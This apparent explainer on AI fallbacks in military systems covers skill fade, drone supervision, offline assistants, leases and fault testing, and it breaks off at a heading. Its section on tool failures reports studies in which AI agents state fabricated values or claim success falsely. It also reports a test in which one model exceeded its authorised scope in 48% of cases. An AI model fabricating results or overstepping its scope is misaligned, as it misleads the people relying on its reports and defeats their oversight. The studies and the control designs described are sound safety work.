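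The participants were not trained controllers, so experts might do better. But the software failed on one conflict in five, often enough to keep people alert. Operators whose system fails once a month could be even slower. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people reacted more slowly as their trust in the automation rose. The 2025 experiment did not reproduce this, so supervisors cannot yet predict a slow handover by asking operators how much they trust the system.

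Even brief reliance on AI can make people perform worse without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave fraction problems to 585 people, about half of whom had an AI assistant that supplied answers on request. The researchers removed the assistant after 11 problems. On the last three, people who had used it averaged 71% correct, against 77% for the others. An earlier version of the experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its selection method may have kept more of the weaker participants in the AI group.

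People who mostly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. They chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect their habits, although the groups had similar scores beforehand. The problems were also about fractions, so the result may not apply to air defence. Still, it is a reason to design a recognition model that shows the officer its evidence and prompts the officer for a judgement, instead of only displaying labels.

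People's scores with AI can also be a poor guide to how they will do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people who had chosen AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. These groups were also self-selected. But the AI users' scores with help overestimated their later scores without it, and an army that measures a unit's readiness only with the AI running could likewise overestimate how the unit would do without it.

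### Skills that fade

Loss of skill over months is harder to measure than a drop after 15 minutes. The best-known field evidence, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), comes from medicine. After clinics introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies, experienced doctors found growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. This is a warning sign, but it does not prove that skills declined, because the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients differed between the two periods, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

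Research on pilots has found that automation leaves their manual skills largely intact, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next. If gun crews are similar, they might still aim a gun quickly by hand but be slower to realise that a reported target makes no sense. A drill that tests only speed would not detect that decline. The US Army's inquiry into the Patriot shootings criticised training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking.

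The US Navy has already had to revive one fading skill, navigation by the stars. The Naval Academy stopped requiring it around the turn of the century and resumed teaching it in 2015 amid worries about attacks on satellite navigation. A navigator measures a star's angle above the horizon with a sextant and compares it with printed tables. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree shifts the result by one nautical mile, and a clock that is four seconds wrong can shift it by up to another nautical mile. The method is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour, and it requires a clear sky and a practised navigator.

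*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper on employers, treats practice as an investment, because keeping people involved when the AI does the job better reduces output now but builds the skill needed when the AI fails. Suppose the officer takes 10 minutes to find targets with the model and 30 without it. Doing one mission in ten by hand raises the total time for ten missions from 100 minutes to 120. The extra 20 minutes matter little in an exercise but could lead to deaths in combat, so most of the practice has to happen beforehand.

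The *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, which senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton introduced in June 2026, would require the Pentagon to run experiments that compare troops' performance with and without AI, track how well they keep their skills when the AI is unavailable, and time how long they take to recover lost skills. The Pentagon would also have to check whether training and PACE planning prepare troops for AI being unavailable. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the proposal in its draft of the annual defence bill.

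The bill requires research and recommendations but no training. The assessment could start as late as 1 August 2027, and the first report is due a year after the bill becomes law. If the bill became law in December 2026, researchers could have as little as four months for the first report. They would also need to measure troops' skills before the troops start using AI, and each new system in service leaves fewer people who haven't used it.

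Skills are of little use without the equipment they require. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* therefore argues that the US military should bring back selected training and retire proven stand-alone technologies more slowly.

### One operator and twenty drones

A skilled and well-equipped operator can still have too many machines to look after. The number one person can handle depends on how long a machine can go without attention compared with how long it takes to attend to it, as *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) notes. A common rule of thumb is:

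machines per operator = time each can be left alone ÷ time to attend to each + 1.

If a drone can be left alone for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can look after 20, provided the drones need attention one at a time.

Suppose a jammer blocks satellite navigation for all 20 drones at once but leaves their control links working. The operator has to find each drone's position by comparing its camera image with a map, which takes one minute per drone. The operator starts on the first drone immediately, so the average wait is 9.5 minutes and the last drone waits 19. At 20 metres a second, it could fly almost 23 kilometres in that time. If each handover takes 12 seconds longer, as in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the last drone waits nearly 23 minutes. If the jammer also cuts the control links, the operator cannot help any of them.

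On an ordinary day, if each drone needs a minute of help once every 100 minutes, at random times, the same operator is busy only 20% of the time and a drone waits about 8 seconds on average. A manager who saw those figures might assign the operator even more drones, but jamming makes the average wait more than 70 times as long.

| Operators for 20 drones | Longest wait when all need help at once | Time each is busy on an ordinary day |
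|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 minutes | 20% |
| 2 | 9 minutes | 10% |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 5% |
| 10 | 1 minute | 2% |

Few armies would pay four people to be idle 95% of the time, especially if they bought the drones to save on operators. Borrowing operators from another unit during an attack is cheaper, but each of them suddenly has to take on unfamiliar drones. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 34 people watched short clips of simulated drones and were asked which colour of drone had disappeared. Adding two or four drones from one clip to the next had little consistent effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. The task tested only monitoring, and taking control of the drones would probably be harder. Grosvenor and colleagues cite field trials in which one person supervised 100 robots, but that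 person's workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload.

A civilian fleet had the same problem in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service sooner.

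Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That is reasonable at a junction, where a car's sensors can detect whether the road is clear. An armed drone that did the equivalent would ask for human confirmation less often just when jamming and confusion make mistakes more likely.

Armies can shorten the queue without giving the drones more authority. The operator could send one order to the whole group, such as "climb and circle", and then help the drones closest to civilians or a border first. Drones that get no help in time would follow their stored routine. If each drone can circle for five minutes before it has to return, the operator can help five of them and the other 15 will leave. The commander therefore needs a plan that still works with a quarter of the drones.

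## What should a language-model assistant do while cut off from headquarters?

An assistant that summarises reports, plans supply or drafts orders usually has hours to deal with a lost connection, whereas the drones in the previous section had minutes before they had to turn for home. An officer can also still correct most of what the assistant writes. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports that developers are already building, testing or selling language-model agents that combine intelligence data and help manage a battle. An agent is a language model that can also act by calling other programs, known as its tools, such as a stock database or an ordering system.

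When a language-model assistant loses its link to headquarters, it may, like a jammed drone, have to rely on a weaker model that runs on site. It also stops receiving new information, but it can keep writing fluent orders based on information about the battle that is six hours old.

### A ladder of four fallbacks

Suppose the gun battery has an assistant on its command-post computer. The assistant has a series of fallbacks, each needing less equipment but covering fewer tasks than the one before.

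| Rung | What it needs | Reasonable tasks | Tasks to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large remote model | A working link | Compare plans, draft orders for an officer to check, find contradictions between reports | Approving its own orders |
| Small local model | A field computer and power | Summarise reports already received, find passages in manuals, fill in standard forms | Legal judgements, target choice, new plans |
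| Fixed rules and templates | Any working computer | Add up stock, calculate fuel for a known distance, reject incomplete forms | Free text, and cases the programmer did not foresee |
| Paper and voice | Practised people | Orders and reports in a standard format | Fast searches through many documents |

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the legal judgement of nine models on 136 tactical scenarios based on wars since 1945. Experts in military law wrote checklists, which three large models used to score whether each recommendation obeyed the law. The six large models tested complied in 76–92% of the situations where a legal limit applied. The three small models, which ran on a gaming laptop, complied in only 31–38.5%, and they often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these are protected.

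Compression made the small models worse. It is tempting on a field computer because storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model with 4 billion parameters from 8 gigabytes to 2.

| Model | Legal compliance at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Decision quality (0 to 1) at 16 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% / 27.0% / 14.5% | 0.19 / 0.15 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% / 23.5% / 12.0% | 0.22 / 0.12 |
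| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% / 19.0% / 7.5% | 0.17 / 0.10 |

When compressed, Qwen3.5-4B lost about a fifth of its decision quality but more than three-fifths of its legal compliance. A unit that checked only the general quality of the model's plans could miss most of the damage.

These scores concern tactical decisions, so they are little guide to how well a small model summarises a report. Better hardware would also help. The three large open models in the test complied in 76–82% of cases, and an army could run one on a server near the front. TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* reports that the software company Palantir has begun deploying shipping containers of Nvidia hardware for this kind of local computing. But a container is harder to hide than a laptop and needs far more power.

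Some tasks suit a small model because a person can check its answer against a document. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) proposes an assistant that runs without a network, retrieves passages from military doctrine and shows the analyst where each answer came from, so the analyst can read the original passage in case the model misread it.

A replacement model should not inherit the permissions of the model it replaces. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), language models helped simulated teams of defenders decide who should deal with each intruder. Giving a low-cost model more authority over these assignments raised the share of intruders that got through by 38 percentage points. A near-frontier model with high authority did about as well as the low-cost model with low authority. The software that switches the battery to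 its local model should therefore reduce the assistant's authority at the same time.

The officer also needs to know which model is answering. Killcommons, whose medical imaging system keeps working offline, counts the clinician's unchanged workflow as an advantage, whatever the state of the network. The consistency is convenient, but a clinician who doesn't know that a smaller model wrote the report has no reason to read it more carefully. A label such as "local model, last update 07:40" would solve this.

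The assistant should also have a limit on how long it works unsupervised. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, recommends such a limit and warns that errors accumulate over long sequences of actions. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of completing a task without an error is 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty.

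### Which actions should wait

Deferral means holding an action until someone can confirm it. An assistant that deferred every action would be useless, but the battery can avoid this if it sorts actions beforehand by whether anyone can undo them.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | What the assistant does while cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise reports or draft an order | Yes, by deleting the text | Does it, and marks the age of the information |
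| Reserve shells from the battery's own stock | Yes, by releasing them | Does it, with an end time |
| Order a delivery from the depot | Only until the trucks leave | Puts it in a queue |
| Delete old records | No, unless a copy exists | Puts it in a queue |
| Order guns to fire | No | Leaves it to the officer |

An action can stop being reversible once someone relies on it. An officer can delete a mistaken summary at 09:00, but if a commander reads it and makes a decision at 09:30, deleting it afterwards won't undo that decision. Actions that are reversible individually can also cause harm in combination. If the assistant reserves 20 shells for each of ten possible fire missions, it has tied up 200 shells, and the battery may refuse a real request because it appears to have none left. The assistant therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each action.

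A queued action needs a record that lets somebody judge it hours later:

- the action, with a unique number and the name of whoever approved it
- the time the assistant queued it
- the evidence for it, with the age of each fact
- the conditions that must still hold when it runs
- the time it expires.

The unique number lets the depot recognise duplicate orders. If the link fails just after the battery sends an order, the battery cannot tell whether the depot received it, so its computer sends the order again with the same number. If the depot already has the first copy, it ignores the second, which might otherwise cause it to send the trucks twice.

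### A resupply order that waits six hours

At 08:00 an artillery battery has 100 shells and wants 300, so the assistant drafts an order for 200, to be delivered to the orchard where the guns are. The link is down, so the order waits in the queue. At 11:00 the battery moves 12 kilometres to a quarry. Around noon a neighbouring unit, contacted by voice radio, gives it 120 shells. By the time the link returns at 14:00, the battery has fired 60 shells.

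| | At 08:00 | At 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the guns | Orchard | Quarry |
| Shells on hand | 100 | 160 |
| Shells needed to reach 300 | 200 | 140 |
| Bridge on the supply route | Open | Closed |

Suppose the computer sends everything in its queue. The depot's software accepts the order and sends two trucks with 200 shells to the orchard, by way of a closed bridge. If the drivers find another route, they arrive at a position that the enemy may have located from the battery's firing and may still be shelling. Even if the trucks survive, they are unavailable for the rest of the afternoon. The battery is still 140 shells short, but its screen shows a filled order, so nobody places another.

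Rechecking the order would catch all of this before any truck left. The battery's computer can compare the delivery point with its own position and the quantity with its current stock. Only headquarters knows about the bridge, so the depot needs to check the order as well. The assistant then drafts a new order for 140 shells at the quarry, and the officer approves it.

An expiry time can cancel an order even when nobody can recheck it. If the battery had already planned its move at 08:00, the order should expire at 11:00. But if the battery moves suddenly in response to enemy fire, the order may not expire until 20:00, and only the recheck will stop it. When an order expires at 11:00, the assistant should tell the officer that the battery still lacks shells, since a voice call might bring some before the link returns.

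The computer should check and carry out the queued items one at a time, because carrying out one can affect whether the next is still valid. For example, two batteries may each have queued an order for the depot's last 200 shells, and checking the orders together would approve both.

Killcommons's system resolves conflicts between records deterministically, so the same conflict always gets the same answer, but that answer may still be wrong. For example, if the latest entry always won, a clinic's 10:00 record could overwrite a medic's 09:00 allergy note that the clinic never received. Some conflicts need a person to look at both versions.

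### Why better software cannot avoid the problem

No program can keep both sides of a broken link up to date, as Gilbert and Lynch proved in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They call a system consistent if it behaves as though there were a single copy of the data, so that anyone who reads a value after a change gets the new value. They call it available if every working computer answers every request it receives. When a network splits into parts that cannot exchange messages, the system has to give up one of these properties.

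To see the proof, suppose the depot has 200 shells at 09:00, and the link then fails. At 10:00 headquarters issues all 200 to another unit. At 10:30 the officer asks the battery's computer how many shells the depot has. No message has arrived, so the computer has the same information it would have if headquarters had issued nothing. Answering "200" would be wrong, and waiting for the link would make the computer unavailable. A more capable language model doesn't help, because it would still have to guess without the update.

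A clock softens the result. Without one, a computer cannot tell a lost message from a late one. With one, it can wait for

2 × the longest message time + the longest processing time

and then conclude that a message was lost. If messages take up to 3 seconds each way and headquarters needs 1 second, the limit is 7 seconds. Gilbert and Lynch describe a compromise in which a computer gives correct answers while all messages arrive and possibly outdated ones when they don't. Once the link has worked without losses for a set period, every computer is up to date again.

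Though sensible, this method can mislead its users. After a timeout, the local computer confirms a change to the user while still trying to send it to the central computer. An officer needs to know whether an order has been accepted or only queued, so the screen has to distinguish the two.

The right property to give up depends on the information, and the theorem does not determine it. An outdated map with its date on it is better than no map. An old list of places the guns must not hit is also worth using, because following it rarely makes an attack worse. An old permission to fire into an area is more dangerous, since friendly troops may have moved in. A cautious assistant can therefore keep applying old prohibitions but should not rely on old permissions.

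Headquarters can also divide a resource before the link fails. If it sets aside 50 of the depot's 200 shells for the battery, the battery can plan to use those 50 and headquarters can issue the other 150, so they cannot promise the same shell twice. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither can find out the current total. But if the battery needs none of its 50, they sit unused in the depot while another unit runs short.

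### Permission that ends by itself

A time limit on the 50 shells would reduce that waste. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced this idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the central server may not change the file without that computer's approval. If the server cannot reach the computer, it waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change.

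Headquarters could lease the 50 shells to the battery for four hours and renew the lease every hour. If the last renewal arrives at 09:00 and the link fails at 09:40, the assistant can include the shells in its plans until 13:00 and must then stop. Headquarters can give them to another unit after a small margin for differences between clocks. The lease expires without either side sending a message, whereas an order to withdraw permission would need a working link, and a jammer could block it.

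The same method works for any authority given to an assistant, such as permission to place orders up to a certain size. With these settings, the authority ends three to four hours after the link fails, depending on when the last renewal arrived. As with the time limit on an attack order, a shorter lease is safer, but briefer jamming can then end the authority.

Slow delivery uses up part of the lease:

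usable time = time granted − delivery time − allowance for clock error.

A 30-minute lease that waits 40 minutes for a gap in the jamming has expired by the time it arrives, yet headquarters had to hold the shells for the full 30 minutes. Gray and Cheriton similarly argue that a file lease too short to use is worse than none, because others have to wait and the holder gains nothing. They also suggest setting the length separately for each file. For the battery, leases could last a day for access to manuals and four hours for reserved shells, with no lease for actions that nobody can undo.

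Leases depend on clocks. If the battery's clock runs slow, the assistant may keep using shells that headquarters has already reassigned, whereas a fast clock only makes it give them up early. Many military computers set their clocks by satellite navigation, so someone who spoofed the signal to turn the time back could extend a lease. Designers also have to decide what happens to work in progress when a lease runs out. A truck halfway to the battery, for example, should continue to a safe place rather than stop on the road.

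### Proposals and sales claims

*Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (2026), a preprint on governing AI in disconnected operations, applies a similar idea to all of a system's authority, which shrinks in steps as time passes without verified contact.

| Time without verified contact | What the system may do | What it may no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Everything people approved beforehand | – |
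| 24–48 hours | Sense, classify, report | Recommend attacks |
| 48–72 hours | Sense passively, report its status | Classify actively, work on targeting |
| Over 72 hours | Protect itself, send a locating signal | Any part of the mission |

Before the mission, representatives of the command, legal and safety staffs sign a package that sets these limits, and nobody may change it while the system is cut off. The preprint also covers an easily missed clock fault. If the battery that powers a computer's clock fails, the date may jump back to 1970. A simple program would then calculate a negative time since the last contact, count it as less than 24 hours, and restore full authority. The proposed design instead treats any date before the start of the mission as a sign of tampering and withdraws all authority.

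The schedule would not have prevented the mistaken delivery to the orchard, because the link was down for only six hours and the assistant would have had full authority throughout. Commanders can shorten the steps for a particular mission, but time since contact is only a rough measure of how much has changed, so the recheck is still necessary. The design is also untested, and its figure of about 15 milliseconds per decision for all the checks is an engineering estimate with a stated uncertainty of 40%. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) likewise proposes limiting an agent's authorised acts to a set period and scope.

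Killcommons's imaging system is closer to practical use, but the public evidence for it is weak. He says in his slides that pilot work demonstrated local AI without interruptions to the workflow, but he also describes the evaluation as a "measurement framework only" and promises figures once it is complete. Two of the planned measures would be especially useful for judging deferral: how many queued items the system sends after reconnection, and how much manual work it takes to reconcile the records.

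Public results from field use of offline supply software are hard to find. Andreas Hellander of Scaleout told TechRadar that a cut-off computer keeps using its last approved model and stores its data until a link returns. He acknowledged that local supply decisions may not be best for the wider force. This is a vendor's description of its own design and includes no performance measurements.

### What agents do when a tool fails

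Researchers have measured how agents behave when their tools stop working, though in office-style tasks rather than military ones. A broken link causes this kind of failure because the stock database or ordering system no longer responds properly.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests while deliberately causing faults. Across 2,100 runs, the agents found the right answer 46% of the time, with individual agents ranging from 19% to 68%. In 17% of runs, they stated a false or unsupported answer as fact. In the rest, they reported the failure or gave no result. The type of fault mattered more than the choice of agent.

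| Fault | Right answer | False answer stated as fact | Failure reported or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data arrives | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The tool times out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. If a weak connection drops halfway through a stock report, an assistant could undercount shells in the same way.

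Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper difference. They made tools return unusable results and counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated an unsupported value or invented a reason for withholding one. Their main model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error or a timeout. But 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success but returned a blanked-out value, and 18.6% were dishonest when the data was outdated.

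The two studies' results on incomplete data seem to conflict, because Sethi and colleagues recorded only 3.5% dishonest answers when the tool's reply was cut short. The likely explanation is that the replies in their study stopped before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, whereas half a table can still look complete.

A simple program can make such a gap obvious. For example, if each stock report begins with its number of rows, the program can count the rows received and return an error when some are missing. Kaynar and colleagues tested a similar change, replacing a misleading partial result with a plain refusal at the same point in the task. False answers fell from 35% to 16%, and correct answers rose from 42% to 60.5%, presumably because more agents looked for the data elsewhere.

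Other remedies did less to prevent false answers caused by partial data. An instruction never to invent values reduced false answers overall but left the rate for partial data at about 40%. A monitor using a stronger model cut that rate only from 38% to 32%, and a cut-off unit may not have a stronger model available. A version of the monitor that checked the final answer with only ordinary code did not reduce it. Turning off the agents' written reasoning, which might be tempting on a slow field computer, raised the rate of false answers across all faults from 17% to 26%.

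The format of the answer also affects honesty. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin with a line stating whether it had retrieved a usable value, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The same line helped less in prompts from three commercial or open-source agent frameworks, where the rates were still 3.6–6.1%.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which the failure was plainly visible. The models still claimed success without evidence in 22.8% of their replies. Telling them to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%. Requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8%, and the share of useful replies rose from 75% to 99%. Tools failed in every task, so the experiment could not show whether the format also causes needless reports of failure when tools work.

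The models that Zhu and colleagues tested made false claims despite a visible failure, while Sethi and colleagues' main model did not. Pressure from the user probably explains much of the difference. In the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, false claims reached 85% when the request forced a choice but were close to zero when the request was neutral. A commander who demands a yes or no on whether the shells have arrived applies the same kind of pressure, so the reply format should always allow "unknown".

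Smaller models were not consistently worse at reporting failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers most often in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment (26%) but falsely claimed success least often in Zhu and colleagues' (6%). An army therefore has to test its chosen model together with the tools and reply format it will use offline.

An agent can also respond to an obstacle by going beyond its orders. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, GPT-6 Astra runs on remote servers, so a battery that has lost its link would be using a different model.

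The limits should therefore hold even if the model does not restrain itself. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* enforces them in a separate component that the AI cannot bypass, as in runtime assurance. For the battery, this could be a short program between the assistant and the ordering system. It would reject any order with an expired lease, an old position or a missing approval, even if the assistant described the order as urgent and fully checked.

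## How can a force show that its fallbacks work?

A program that rejects expired supply orders is easy to test, because someone can enter an old date and see whether the program rejects the order. A drone's lost-link routine is much harder to test, because it runs rarely, and often when the drone is jammed, far from its crew and low on charge. If the routine fails, the crew may lose both the drone and the record of what went wrong.

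The number of possible switches between modes also grows quickly. The battery's drone has four modes, so it can switch directly between them in 4 × 3 = 12 ways. A version with a weapon that can be armed or safe in each mode has eight states and 8 × 7 = 56 possible switches. Each mode can pass its own tests while a switch between two of them fails. The Fire Scout helicopter that flew towards Washington in 2010 probably had a fault of this kind.

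### The risk per mission

Let d be the chance that conditions degrade during a mission, m the chance that the monitor misses it, and f the chance that the fallback fails after the monitor has triggered it. Then

risk = d × (m + (1 − m) × f).

With d at 20%, m at 5% and f at 2%, the risk is 0.20 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.0138, or about 1.4%. Out of 1,000 missions, conditions degrade in 200. The monitor misses 10 of these and triggers the fallback in the other 190, where it fails about four times.

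With these figures, improving the monitor helps more than improving the fallback. A perfect fallback would still leave a risk of 1%, while halving the monitor's misses would lower it to 0.9%. But the formula leaves out false alarms, which usually increase when the monitor is made more sensitive. If false alarms triggered the fallback in 80 of the 800 healthy missions, a 2% fallback failure rate would add one or two failures.

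The formula also needs a value for d, which the enemy can change. With enough jammers, d approaches 100% and the risk rises to 6.9% per mission.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a fallback gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

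(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Ordinary missions needed if 1% use the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 6,000 |
| 2% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |

A fleet that flies 100 missions a day would need more than eight years to fly 300,000. Even a fallback with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. After one failure, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

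The trials must also be independent, which is hard to arrange. Suppose the outcome depends entirely on the type of jammer, and the testers used ten types across their 3,000 flights. They have effectively run only ten trials, and as many as 26% of the enemy's jammer types could still defeat the drone.

### Causing faults on purpose

Testers can avoid the 300,000 missions by causing the faults themselves, which engineers call fault injection. Every flight then exercises the fallback.

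| Fault | How testers can cause it | What they measure | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Switch off the radio, or jam it on a range | Time to trigger, and whether the routine finishes | A weak link that still passes some messages |
| False position | Feed a drifting signal into the receiver by cable | How far the drone strays before it rejects the signal | A slower drift than any they tried |
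| Blinded camera | Cover the lens, or add fog to recorded images | Missed failures and false alarms | Smoke or camouflage that nobody thought of |
| Frozen software | Stop one program in flight | Whether the fallback starts without it | A fault that stops two programs together |

Fault injection is especially useful for faults that depend on timing. Suppose a command cancels the lost-link routine only if it arrives within a particular tenth of a second, and commands arrive at random about every ten seconds. Each random loss of the link then has about a 1% chance of exposing the fault, so there is a 37% chance that 100 losses would all fail to expose it. A tester who sends a command in that tenth of a second can find the fault on the first attempt.

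Many of these tests can run in a simulator or on a bench with the drone's real computer. A smaller number of flights can check that the simulator is realistic. The tests can measure m and f, but d has to come from records of real missions.

### The balloon without batteries

The fallback's failure rate, f, must also be measured under the conditions that trigger the fallback. Suppose the drone's flight home fails 2% of the time when a ridge blocks the link, but 90% of the time when a jammer blocks both the link and satellite navigation. If each causes half of all link losses, f is 46%, and the risk per mission is 9.7% instead of 1.4%. Testers who only switched off the radio would miss this common-cause failure.

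A balloon in the US Army's JLENS system had a weakness of this kind. JLENS used radar on two moored balloons in Maryland to watch for cruise missiles and other low-flying threats. On 28 October 2015, one balloon broke its tether at about 5,200 feet after problems that had built up over 13 hours, according to Fighter Sweep's *Pentagon* (2016). A pressure sensor called a pitot tube failed, and the ground crew did not detect or fix the problem, so the fans that should have kept up the air pressure did not run. Army Times' *After blimp’s wild ride, JLENS program will fly again, NORAD says* reports that the tail fins lost pressure, which made the balloon unstable and increased the tension on the tether until it broke.

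The balloon carried an automatic device that should have deflated it and brought it down within two miles. Instead, it drifted across Pennsylvania for hours, dragging a cable about a mile long that damaged power lines and cut electricity to 35,000 people.

*Runaway blimp crash-lands after wild chase by F-16s* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that the deflation device needed electricity and that the tether held the balloon's electrical wiring. The break that should have triggered the device therefore also cut its main power. Backup batteries should have kept the device running, but nobody had installed them. A US Northern Command spokesman confirmed this explanation in *Pentagon supports restarting tests involving runaway blimp* (Burns, 2016), and stressed that the missing batteries had not contributed to the breakaway.

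The balloon carried other emergency batteries. In a page of the U.S. Army's (2017) accident report, investigators describe three that powered emergency blowers, which were still running in the final pictures of the balloon. An inspector who checked only whether the balloon had emergency batteries could have passed it.

A design review would not have revealed that the batteries were missing, and a test with the tether's power on might not have either. The ground crew could have discovered the problem by disconnecting that power and checking whether the deflation device still responded. For this balloon, f was 100%, whatever the designers had calculated. A drone's software can prevent the same mistake by blocking takeoff until each fallback has passed a check while running on its own power supply.

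### What US practice demands

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires additional tests of each new or revised operating state when a weapon changes after its first operational tests. A change to the "state transition matrix", a table of how the system can move from one state to another, may also require new operational tests of the whole weapon. Suppose an update lets an armed drone go straight from mode 4 to mode 1 when its link and navigation return. No mode has changed, but the drone can now resume an attack without the checks it used to make in between.

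The general duty to test applies to armed systems no matter how the department buys them. But states and transitions are retested only "as directed by the DOT&E", the Pentagon's operational test office. The directive also doesn't specify a number of trials.

The directive requires weapons to follow the military system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. According to the standard, as quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, software reliability cannot be estimated in the same way as hardware reliability. A bearing wears out, but a software fault is usually present from the start and appears when certain inputs trigger it. Repeating an identical test 3,000 times may therefore reveal little more than running it once.

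The standard instead bases the amount of checking on how much control the software has and how severe an accident could be. Slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, reproduce the standard's grades, where 1 requires the most checking.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
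| Redundant, fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Grade 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. Grade 2 does not require the code analysis. A developer who adds redundant protection to autonomous software can reduce the work from grade 1 to grade 2, even where failure would be catastrophic. The reduction rewards developers for adding fallbacks, but it is justified only if no single cause can disable both the software and its protection. Code analysis also has limited value for a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends mainly on learned weights.

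According to other NDIA slides, analysts calculating accident risk typically assume that software always fails. If both the monitor and the fallback are software, this assumption raises the example's risk from 1.4% to the full 20%. The developer would then need protection that does not depend on software, such as a mechanical safety feature in the fuze.

The civil standard for runtime assurance is more specific about fallbacks. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) addresses uncrewed aircraft whose AI has not gone through the usual certification process. It defines the conditions in which the aircraft is protected as an overlap:

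protected conditions = conditions a monitor covers ∩ conditions a fallback covers.

If a drone's monitor works only in clear air and its fallback works only below 20 metres a second, the drone is protected only when it flies below that speed in clear air. The standard requires designers to calculate where such conditions overlap and ensure that the runtime assurance system operates only there. Several of the standard's other requirements are easy to turn into tests for a drone.

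| Requirement | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Account for every delay, from sensor reading to completed recovery | Jam the link at top speed and time each step |
| Avoid harmful jolts when control changes | Trigger the fallback in a hard turn |
| Have the fallback ready when the monitor selects it | Remove its battery and check that the drone refuses to take off |
| Support switches from AI to fallback, between fallbacks and back to AI | Jam the link, then satellite navigation, then restore both |
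| Detect and handle failures in the safety components | Freeze the monitor in flight |

The standard only recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between modes. It does not specify how many trials to run, and the level of assurance depends on a separate safety assessment.

ASTM lists faster updates among the benefits of runtime assurance, because developers can change the AI after certification while the protection around it stays the same. This reasoning holds if engineers have proved that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over. If they have only tested it, the tests started from states that the old AI tended to reach. A new model might fly faster or closer to obstacles, and the fallback would then have to take over from states that nobody had tested.

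### Small tests and a smaller test office

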